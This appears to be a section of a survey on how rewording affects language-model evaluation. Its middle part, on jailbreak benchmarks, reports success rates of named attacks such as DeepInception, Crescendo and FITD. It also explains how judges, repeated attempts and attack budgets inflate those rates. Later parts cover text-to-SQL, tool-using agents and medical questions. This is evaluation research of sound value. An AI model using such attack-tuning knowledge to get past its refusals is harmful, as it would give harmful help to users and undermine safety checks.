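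Janeiro and colleagues change the scoring and leave the model alone. Their method, ParaEval, has Claude Opus 4.6 write about five paraphrases of every answer option, wrong ones included, and scores each option by its most probable version:

$$\hat{s}_i = \max_j \log P\big(a_i^{(j)} \mid q\big),$$

where $q$ is the question and $a_i^{(j)}$ is version $j$ of option $i$. On MMLU, the gap between their English and Spanish models with 3 billion parameters shrank from 3.8 points to 0.5. On the easy science test, the gap between the ordinary English model and the one trained on back-translated text shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. Both results are good evidence that the original gaps came largely from wording.

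ParaEval doesn't always raise scores. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, accuracy fell for both the English and the Spanish models, apparently because the wrong options had been easy to dismiss in their original wording. The method may also favor the correct option, because Claude first answers the question in its own words and the researchers add that answer to the list only if it is right. This matters little when they compare two models on the same list, but it makes a ParaEval score a poor measure of how much a model knows.

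## How the scoring of answers changes the reported success rate

Most of the benchmarks above have an answer key, so scoring a reply is fairly simple. Safety researchers test whether a model that refuses a harmful request still refuses it after rewording, and they call a method for getting past the refusal a *jailbreak*. These tests have no answer key, so a judge has to decide whether each reply gives real help, and replies range from flat refusals through vague or garbled text to full compliance. The choice of judge and the number of replies it scores for each request can each change the attack success rate by tens of percentage points.

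### One method under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, the newest of which dates from 2025. They used the same 50 requests throughout and scored the replies in three ways, including keyword matching and a trained classifier. Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The classifier, trained on pairs of replies that people had ranked, gives each reply a risk score and counts it as a success if the score is above 0.5.

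The remaining judge is Qwen3-30B, a language model that follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark. It decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$) and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8},$$

and a reply succeeds if $z$ is above 0.5. A reply with 3 for both ratings scores exactly 0.5 and fails. With a 4 for either rating, it scores 0.625 and passes.

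One of the eight methods rewrites the request. The table gives its success rates in percent.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Trained classifier | 4 | 8 | 34 |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT criteria | 0 | 4 | 64 |

On Qwen3, the method's success rate is either 100% or close to zero, depending on the judge. Keyword matching gives the highest rate in every column. The StrongREJECT judge is stricter than the classifier on Llama 2 and Qwen3 but much more lenient on Vicuna. Across all three models, the DeepInception method scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT judge.

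Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. They may define success differently, or use the same definition and make different mistakes. Finding out which is right requires human labels for the individual replies, which Nguyen and colleagues did not collect. In one case, though, the error is clear. Another method averaged 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the StrongREJECT judge, so it ranked first of the eight methods under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna replies that the classifier's selection step had picked, and 31 only restated the request. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives no help.

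Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that any of their differences are statistically significant. They ran the experiment once and say they still have to verify the code for rescaling scores and selecting replies. The gap between 66% and 4% is 31 requests out of 50, which is too large for the choice of requests to explain. The gap between 4% and 0% is two requests and could easily be chance. They say all three judges scored the same set of replies. If so, luck in generating the replies can't explain the differences between judges, although it could explain some of the differences between methods.

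In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), one attack's reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88%, depending on which language model acted as judge. That range overstates the effect of scoring alone, because the judging model also steered the attack and each figure comes from a separate run. The paper's own scoring method narrowed the spread to between 12 and 28 percentage points, depending on the attack. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compares judges' verdicts reply by reply and finds them only moderately correlated.

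### Checking judges against people

*Precision* and *recall* measure the two kinds of mistakes a judge can make. Precision is the share of the replies a judge flags that people also consider harmful, and recall is the share of the harmful replies that it flags. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 replies, each labelled by three people. The replies come from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests, and the first judge in the table is the classifier that HarmBench's developers trained. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures and gives the success rate each judge would report for these replies.

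| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3 |

The classifier flags too many answers, and the three language models miss too many. The language models are small and date from 2024, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a large current model would probably do better. However, many papers use small open models as judges because they cost little.

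Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering the rate from 53% to 44%, which is close to the human figure. It doesn't help when the judge has low recall. With Qwen2.5 7B as the judge, the rate stays at 8% because the correction doesn't account for harmful replies the judge missed.

Judges also do worse on replies produced by attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models, the newest from 2025, under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. One of them was the HarmBench classifier, which agreed with people 90% of the time in Gao's test. Part of the difference arises because the researchers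 labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Their result therefore describes accuracy on doubtful replies and doesn't cover harmful replies that the other judge missed.

People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies as harmful and the other 5,205 as harmless, so only about 22% of the flags were correct. The paper reverses the percentages for the two groups, but it also notes that the number of replies falls as the harm rating rises, which fits the counts.

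### Equal safety, unequal scores

A judge with known errors would do little damage to comparisons if it made the same errors everywhere. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when it doesn't. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $TPR$ the judge's recall and $FPR$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the expected reported rate is

$$E[ASR] = TPR \cdot \alpha + FPR \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

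In one example, an attack truly succeeds half the time against each of two systems, and the judge scores 80% of each system's replies correctly. For the first system, the judge correctly flags 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the reported success rate is 46%. For the second, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second system looks 14 percentage points less safe, although the two are equally safe. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% for both systems.

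Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judges' error rates could also differ between the original and reworded requests in a single test. Suppose a model never complies, but a judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies to the original requests and 10% of its replies to the reworded ones, because those replies ramble more. The measured success rate would then rise by eight percentage points, as if rewording had weakened the model's refusals.

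Poorly chosen requests can also inflate the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found some that no reasonable policy would forbid a model to answer. Of the ten in the political activity category, they judged one a clear violation of the developer's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A model does nothing wrong by answering the harmless ones, but each answer raises the success rate.

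### What repeated attempts do to a rate

A request usually counts as a success if any of the replies to it passes, so, as noted earlier, more attempts raise the rate even if the method is no better. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance that all $K = 90$ attempts fail is $0.99^{90}$, or about 0.40, so the chance of at least one success is about 60%.

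| Attempts per request | Chance of at least one success when each has a 1% chance (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 39.5 |
| 90 | 59.5 |
| 392 | 98.1 |

The assumptions seldom hold exactly. An attack that learns from its failures becomes more likely to succeed with later attempts. Requests also differ in difficulty, and averaging their per-attempt chances first overstates the success rate over many attempts. Suppose half of the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but the expected success rate over 90 attempts is 42%, rather than the 60% calculated from the average, because attempts on the second half never succeed.

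The last row of the table comes from a 2023 paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method drew 392 replies per request and kept the most promising, while the old one got a single reply at the end of its search. They compare this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, which they call *conceptual coherence*, and if the judge and the requests measure that quantity accurately, which they call *measurement validity*.

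In their own test, they sent the 160 requests unchanged to Llama 2 7B and drew 50 replies to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreak methods on this model with about 50 attempts each. The best method reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeating the original request did about as well as nearly all the elaborate methods. Tests of rewording methods therefore need a baseline like the one in the SECA tests, where the original request gets the same number of attempts.

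In a similar test, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. In the main experiment, with one reply per request, this model's success rate was 0% under all three judges. With 100 replies, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT judge. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

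Repeated sampling also compounds the judge's mistakes, by the same formula. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, then with 50 attempts per request it will flag at least one reply for 39.5% of requests, even if the model never complies. Mistakes alone would produce the 50% in this experiment if the judge flagged only about 0.7% of harmless replies. Gao's and Schwinn's results suggest that most judges probably make mistakes more often than that.

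One of the researchers read replies by hand and estimated that about 42% of the requests had drawn at least one real success. This suggests that most of the 50% is genuine and that a model that refuses once may comply on a later try. But the reading was informal and had no written criteria, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the idea that training only makes harmful replies rarer as a hypothesis. Schwinn and colleagues find that judges' false alarms most inflate the success rates of attacks that rely on drawing very many replies, so checking such a rate requires examining the replies judged successful as well as the judge's general accuracy.

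### Rankings under a different budget

The number of attempts affects jailbreak success rates, as it does for the search attacks on classifiers described earlier, and can change how the methods rank. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues' rewriting method scored 64% with the StrongREJECT judge when it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception scored 32% with one reply per request. When the researchers cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five replies, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%.

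The experiment gave the rewriting method both fewer attempts and fewer starting points, so it can't show how much of the 82-point swing comes from each change. The methods also use different amounts of computation for the same number of replies, because rewriting also calls a model to revise the request and check for refusals. Each set-up was run only once, so a repeat might give a somewhat different gap, but it is unlikely to restore the original order.

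*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, May 2026) varied the budget and the judge separately for five published methods that work over several turns of conversation. In the first setting, each method kept its original judge and its original budget of up to 50 exchanges with the model. The tight budget allowed ten exchanges and no restarts. The strict rule required three judges to agree that a reply was harmful. The table shows success rates in percent against GPT-5 (August 2025) on 159 requests.

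| Method | Original budget and judge | Tight budget | Three judges agree | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo rises from last place in the first column to second place in the last column, while FITD falls from second place to last. FITD's success rate depends little on its large budget but heavily on its own judge. ActorBreaker, by contrast, loses 20 points under the tight budget and nine under the stricter judging. Across the four models, the tight budget lowered some methods' rates by up to 36 points, and the agreement rule lowered rates by 5 to 69 points. One of the largest drops was FITD's on GPT-4o, from 86.8% to 17.6%.

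The agreement rule is a fair test of how much a result depends on one judge, but it poorly estimates how often GPT-5 gives harmful help. Requiring agreement can only lower a rate, and a single judge with poor recall can lower it a lot. The methods also used their own judges' verdicts to decide what to try next. If a search stops once its own judge reports a success, the other judges never score what a longer search would have found.

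### Reporting more than the best setting

Most attacks also have settings, and papers tend to publish the result for the best one. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one published attack on Mistral 7B in nine settings, which combined three standing instructions for the attacking model with one, two or three rounds of revision. The best setting succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, and the average across settings was 39.7%. For 88% of the requests, at least one of the nine settings succeeded.

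They propose two measures to publish beside the best rate. *Union coverage* is the share of requests on which any tested setting succeeds, here 88%. The *variant sensitivity measure* is the gap between the best and the mean rate, as a share of the best:

$$VSM = \frac{69 - 39.7}{69} = 0.425.$$

A sensitivity near 0 means that the published figure is typical of the attack, and one near 1 means that it comes from a single unusually good setting. One attack with 36 settings had a sensitivity of 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B, with a best rate of 17%, a mean of 2.7% and a union of 43% across settings. The newest model tested was Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model from 2025.

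Maple and colleagues recommend reporting the new measures alongside the best success rate. They agree that the best rate describes an attacker who uses the strongest single setting, but reply that an attacker can also try several, and that different settings succeed on different requests. Adding the measures takes little extra work, since a paper that reports a best setting must already have run the others.

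The mean success rate and the sensitivity both depend on which settings a researcher includes, which limits comparisons between papers. The mean of 39.7% includes settings with only one round of revision, which an attacker would have no reason to prefer. Among the three-round settings, the mean rises to 59% and the sensitivity falls from 0.425 to about 0.14.

Repeated attempts are also a problem for union coverage, because trying three settings gives three chances to succeed, and it is unclear how much the differences between the settings add. The three-round settings succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If their successes were independent, the union would be 93%, but it was 88%. The settings therefore overlapped more than independent ones would, and three runs of the best setting might have reached as many requests. The experiment ran each setting only once per request, so it didn't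 test this. The union also includes any request where the judge wrongly marked an answer as a success in at least one setting.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the success rate against the number of attempts. The plot would show both the single-attempt rate, which matters for an ordinary user, and the rate that a persistent attacker could reach. Readers could also compare two methods at any number of attempts.

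### Judges react to wording too

Rewording a language-model judge's instructions can change its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, from October 2026, measures how much. Five judge models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, scored texts from 12 datasets using the original instructions and the four paraphrases mentioned in the first section. The judges rated general quality, such as whether an answer was correct or a conversation interesting, but not harm, so the study's figures apply to jailbreak scoring only by analogy.

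The researchers measured agreement between verdicts with Fleiss' kappa, which, like the weighted kappa described earlier, corrects for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs with identical instructions. Across the five wordings, it fell to 0.24 in the paper's headline figure and to an average of 0.40 in its breakdown by task. In an earlier study, paraphrasing the guidelines for human annotators had a much smaller effect, lowering their agreement from 0.81 to 0.72.

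The judges ran with almost no randomness in these tests. When the researchers raised the temperature to 0.7 and left the instructions unchanged, agreement was 0.39, about the same as the average across wordings. Rewording the instructions therefore changed the verdicts roughly as much as a commonly used level of randomness does. A study that reports one run of one judge at such a setting contains about this much noise even if the instructions stay the same.

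The instability matters more for some uses of the verdicts than for others. The correlation with human ratings differed by at most 0.02 between the default wording and the best. Rankings of four models were stable in one dialogue task, but when the judge marked answers to SQuAD questions, 43% of the models' rank positions changed between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. Each ranking used only 100 answers per task, and strong models probably score almost alike on SQuAD, so small differences could have changed their order.

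A judge that is accurate on average can still give a misleading jailbreak success rate. When its verdicts are averaged over many answers, false positives and false negatives partly cancel. But a success rate over many attempts counts a request as a success if the judge labels any one answer harmful, so a single false positive is enough even if every other verdict is correct.

The wording of an answer can also change its score. Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate answers from 1 to 10, then rate versions in a fearful tone that were meant to contain the same information. Ratings fell by 0.44 points with Llama 2 as the judge, 0.86 with Vicuna and 1.95 with Qwen3 8B. Padding the answers with extra words raised the ratings slightly for Llama 2 and Vicuna and lowered them for Qwen3. If a reworded request leads a model to reply in a different tone, part of the change in its score may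 come from the tone.

Combining several wordings of the judge's instructions brings its scores closer to people's. On the three datasets with human ratings, the correlation with people's scores was 0.42 to 0.49 for the default wording and 0.54 to 0.55 for the average of five wordings. *Prompt Lottery* recommends accepting a score only if more than half of the wordings produce it, which gave a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63. But on tasks with more than two possible scores, 41% of cases had no such majority and so received no score, and some of the rule's advantage probably comes from skipping these harder cases. When the researchers filled the gaps with the average, the rule beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets. They also did not test five runs of a single wording, so the gain from combining wordings may come from repetition rather than variety.

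## Rewording tests on database, tool and clinical interfaces

Programs often act on a model's reply before any person reads it. These replies are easier to score than jailbreaks, because a database query either returns the right rows or it doesn't. However, if a model classifies a news story correctly but leaves out a bracket, a program that expects a strict format may stop with an error, even though a person could still see the answer. A reworded request can therefore fail because the model misread it, gave a correct answer in an unusable format, or completed only part of the task.

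### Synonyms for the names in a database

Text-to-SQL systems translate a plain-English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Spider, a benchmark from 2018, includes the question "What is the average, minimum, and maximum age for all French singers?" The correct query is:

```sql
SELECT avg(age), min(age), max(age) FROM singer WHERE country = 'France'
```

Most questions in the Spider text-to-SQL benchmark contain the exact names of the tables and columns they refer to, such as a table named `singer` or a column named `age`, so a model can find them by matching words. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, suspected that models depended on these exact names. A user who has never seen the database might ask about "vocalists" instead of "singers".

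Gan and colleagues built Spider-Syn by replacing words in database questions with synonyms, such as "nation" for "country", and leaving the correct SQL unchanged. Four graduate students chose the synonyms by hand, and native English speakers reviewed them. The students changed 873 of the 1,034 test questions. They did not look for the synonyms that would cause the most errors.

The strongest of the four models in the 2021 tests, RAT-SQL with BERT, fell from 69.7% to 48.2%. The others lost 25 to 29 points. The models still built roughly the right kind of query but more often picked the wrong columns. For RAT-SQL with BERT, the score for choosing SQL keywords fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, while the score for choosing which columns to return fell from 0.91 to 0.70.

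Giving the same model a list of synonyms for each table and column raised its Spider-Syn score to 62.6% without retraining. That is a best case, because the list contained the same synonyms the students had used. A list compiled automatically from word embeddings raised the score to 56.0%.

Some replacements also changed the question. "How many dog pets are raised by female students?" became a question about "puppy pets", but the correct query still searches for dogs because the database has no entry for puppies. A system would be marked wrong for replying that it had no data on puppies. Only 27 questions in the dataset change words for stored values in this way, so they have little effect on the scores.

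### Newer models on Spider-Syn and Dr.Spider

*VCoT-SQL* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the execution accuracy of large language models on both versions, measured by running each query and comparing its result with the correct one.

| Model | Spider (%) | Spider-Syn (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.8 | 77.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 74.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9 | 74.2 | 8.7 |
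| Llama 3 8B | 69.3 | 62.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.3 | 71.3 | 11.0 |
| VCoT-SQL 7B | 88.0 | 80.4 | 7.6 |

The losses are about a third of those in the 2021 tests. Part of the improvement may come from the change of measure, since those tests used exact matching, which marks a correct query wrong if its parts differ from the reference query's. The commercial models in the table all date from 2024 or earlier.

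Results for newer models are hard to interpret. In *SQLStructEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 100 questions from Spider-Syn and 100 from *Dr.Spider* (2023), a related benchmark that alters the question, the database or the SQL. GPT-5-mini scored 74.1% on Spider, 22.9% on Spider-Syn and 12.2% on Dr.Spider. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 75.7%, 33.2% and 24.4%.

GPT-5-mini's low score is more likely due to a fault in the set-up than to the wording, since it is implausible that GPT-5-mini copes far worse with synonyms than GPT-4o does. GPT-5-mini also scored only 14.5% on a sample from BIRD, a harder database benchmark with no substituted synonyms, where Zhang and colleagues report 61.9% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues did not test the original versions of the same 100 questions, so the loss due to rewording is unknown.

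Whole-sentence paraphrases can reduce accuracy more than synonym substitutions. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, generated new questions from the correct SQL queries. Accuracy on Spider fell from 77.1% to 66.9% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 62.9% to 42.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

*SPENCE* (2026) ranks paraphrases by how much their sentence structure differs from the original. All six models it tested lost more than 10 to 15 points on the paraphrases of Spider questions that differed most. The paper treats this as a possible sign that the models had seen Spider in training, but faulty paraphrases could also explain it.

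### Searching for failures in database queries

Spider-Syn is a fixed collection, so it can miss weaknesses that a search attack would find. In *Beyond Static Rules*, Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026) built a search that proposes a reason a model might fail on a question, rewrites the question or the database description accordingly, and checks whether the model's query still returns the right result. It also records and reuses the patterns that work. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a fixed list of patterns from Spider-Syn, Dr.Spider and a third study. The table shows execution accuracy on BIRD, in percent.

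| Model | Original questions | Fixed patterns | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.7 | 24.6 | 8.3 |
| OmniSQL 32B | 63.2 | 30.3 | 14.2 |
| Inf-rl-qwen 32B | 70.5 | 38.2 | 21.9 |

The fixed patterns had already cut accuracy by roughly half, and the search cut it by a further 16 points. Qwen3-32B both wrote the changes and checked that they preserved the correct answer, although Wang and colleagues also report a human evaluation of the checker. The results on Spider are less reliable because some of the figures conflict. For Gemma, the reported attack success rate of 66.3% would leave an accuracy of about 27%, but the paper gives 12.4%.

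### Different queries with the same result

Rewording a question can also change the SQL query a model writes without changing the answer. Zhou and colleagues had models write ten queries for each wording of 200 Spider questions, using paraphrases that people had checked, and compared the most common query structure across wordings. At least one paraphrase changed GPT-5-mini's most common structure on 90% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro's on 19.5%.

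Most of these changes may be harmless. For example, one query may count all rows and another may count singer numbers, but the totals match as long as every row has a singer number. Other changes affect the result only on some data. To find the youngest singer, one query might sort by age and return the first row, while another returns everyone with the lowest age. The results differ only if singers tie for youngest, so a test on one database can miss the difference.

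The experiment does not control for chance, because the researchers drew only one batch of ten queries per wording. A second batch from the same wording might also favour a different structure. The published figures for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus are identical on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

### The right label in a broken format

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured understanding separately from format. They asked eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 AG News stories into four topics. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured text format that programs read, with the label and a short passage and three key phrases copied from the story. They worded the instruction in four ways and ran each version three times.

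The table shows the percentage of replies that contained readable JSON. The last column shows how often the label stayed the same when the instruction was reworded, even if the JSON was broken.

| Model | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Same label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 91–93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 | 83–94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 | 94–95 |
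| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 | 20–35 |

Qwen kept nearly all its labels, but its readable replies fell by two-thirds under two of the versions. Chance doesn't explain the drop, because three runs of the original instruction agreed on whether Qwen's reply contained JSON for 98.4% of the stories. Even without rewording, Olmo, from 2025, gave the same label in all three runs for only 34% of the stories.

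However, the reworded instructions may not have been fully equivalent. The original and version 2 say that the key phrases must be a "list", but versions 1 and 3, the two that broke Qwen's output, omit the word. In the failure the paper prints, Qwen wrote three phrases separated by commas without the brackets that make them a list. The missing word may partly explain Qwen's failures, but it doesn't explain Llama's results, since Llama did well with version 3 and badly with version 2.

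Even the steadier models often broke the other rules. No model met all the requirements in more than 58% of replies under any wording, and none returned JSON without surrounding text in more than about 15%. A program that rejected any extra text would have failed on most replies even with the original wording.

Larger commercial models probably do better. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON in 99.8% of attempts, although they did not reword its instructions. Some software can force a model to produce valid JSON, which would fix a missing bracket but not a wrong label. Maiti and Chowdhury tested the models without such software.

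### Requests that lead to actions

Agents are systems in which a model calls software tools to carry out a task, such as sending an email. A common test of tool use checks whether the model writes each call correctly. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) notes that the functions in one such benchmark, BFCL v4, only return the arguments they receive. A good score on this benchmark doesn't establish that an agent would finish a real task.

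*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether email assistants still completed tasks when users phrased their requests differently. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote each request in ten styles, and a rule-based program added grammatical features of four varieties of English. Automatic checks required each variant to keep every number, address and other protected detail, and GPT-5.4 had to confirm that the request was the same. Two of the researchers labelled 120 variants and agreed completely on whether each one preserved the original intent.

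The tests covered 400 questions about an email archive (EnronQA), 50 conversations that required tool calls (ToolTalk) and 90 office email tasks (WorkBench). A ToolTalk conversation counts as a success only if the agent makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model. The first row gives its score on the original requests in percent, and the other rows give the change from that score in percentage points.

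| Request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | −3.0 | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3 | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

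Indirect wording and Singapore English were the only changes that significantly lowered all three scores. The smaller differences are less certain because the researchers made 42 comparisons with this model without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so about two would look significant by chance.

The agents mostly failed by omitting required actions. Under indirect and formal wording, three models made a smaller share of the required ToolTalk calls, with drops of 7 to 17 percentage points, while the rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. Omissions are easy to miss because the agent may still send a fluent reply.

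Some omissions may be reasonable. To take an invented example, "Cancel my three o'clock meeting" is an order, but "I don't think I can make the three o'clock" could be a request to cancel, postpone or just warn the others. An agent that asks which the user wants would fail a test that expects an immediate cancellation. The paper's check on intent makes such cases less likely, but a hint is usually more open to interpretation than an order.

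Rewording a request can also cause the search system to miss evidence before the model sees it. With BM25, a keyword-matching search formula, verbose requests lowered accuracy on EnronQA by 26 points because the extra words pushed the relevant email out of the top five results. With SPLADE, a neural search system, accuracy fell by only three points. A developer who saw only the final score might retrain the model when the search system caused the errors.

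### Medical questions

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. In one version, a program replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever". In the other, it rearranged or rephrased the sentences. Each test used 100 questions. The table gives the percentage of replies that counted as valid and the percentage of those valid replies that followed the instructions.

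| Model | Valid: original | Valid: synonyms | Valid: new structure | Followed: original | Followed: synonyms | Followed: new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 94.2 | 98.9 | 95.1 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 96.4 | 94.5 |
| BioLlama3 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 93.3 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 95.3 |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.0 | 96.3 | 93.2 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| BioBERT | 98.1 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 90.1 |

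According to the abstract, models "often break down" when the sentence structure changes, but the losses in the table range from about two to seven points. With 100 questions and no margins of error, some of the smaller losses could be due to chance.

The paper's conclusion reports a fall in accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, but these numbers roughly match its figures for valid replies. The paper defines a valid reply only loosely, and in one example counts a wrong diagnosis as invalid. An accuracy of 99% would also be surprising for GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. The figures therefore can't show how often rewording leads to a wrong diagnosis.

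The results for ClinicalBERT and BioBERT raise another doubt, because both are relatives of BERT, built to analyse text rather than write it, and the paper doesn't explain how they produced replies that followed instructions. At least one listed synonym is also wrong, since "auscultation" (listening to the body) is replaced with "stethoscope" (the instrument used to do it).

The study's most useful example is a 72-year-old smoker with a chronic cough. With synonyms in the prompt, the model still diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease but named the JSON field "My answer is" instead of "answer". With a new sentence structure, it diagnosed fluid in the lungs. A program could catch the first error, but a clinician would have to notice the second. The newest general-purpose model in the study was Llama 3, from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants that hospitals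 might buy in 2026.

### How real users phrase requests

These studies get their rewordings from students, crowdworkers, researchers, language models or rules, and none compares them with logs of real requests. Dr.Spider comes closest to collected human phrasing. According to *SQLSpace* (2025), Dr.Spider's developers paid crowdworkers to paraphrase Spider questions, and SQL experts then sorted the results into types. But the crowdworkers were rewording finished questions, and a real user who starts from a need may choose quite different words, as the 1987 study of spontaneous word choice in the first section suggests.

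Chen and colleagues describe their variants as synthetic stress tests and make no claims about speakers. Their program applied the grammatical features of each variety at full strength, while a speaker of Indian or Nigerian English may use only some of them, and fewer in a work email. The ungrammatical requests are also artificial and don't copy the mistakes of any particular group.

Rewording tests also leave out questions with missing context, such as one from a user who forgets to say which month's sales figures they want, because the tests require every name, number and condition to be kept. *GLARE* (2026), which describes a system for querying explanations of a model's behaviour, tested something closer to this. Replacing words with synonyms didn't reduce the accuracy of its fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, but deleting words at random did the most damage of any change, leaving only 42.6% of the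 model's queries correct. Some deletions removed information the model needed, so asking the user for it would have been better than guessing.

Without data from real use, nobody can convert these results into an expected failure rate. If $w_j$ is the share of users' requests phrased in style $j$, and $\Delta_j$ is the loss in accuracy for that style, the average loss is

$$\sum_j w_j\,\Delta_j.$$

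The experiments estimate $\Delta_j$, but $w_j$ has to come from observation. On ToolTalk, the loss for indirect requests is 22.4 points. If all other requests do as well as the originals, the average loss is 2.2 points when 10% of users phrase requests indirectly and 9.0 points when 40% do. A user who always writes indirectly would face the full 22.4-point loss.
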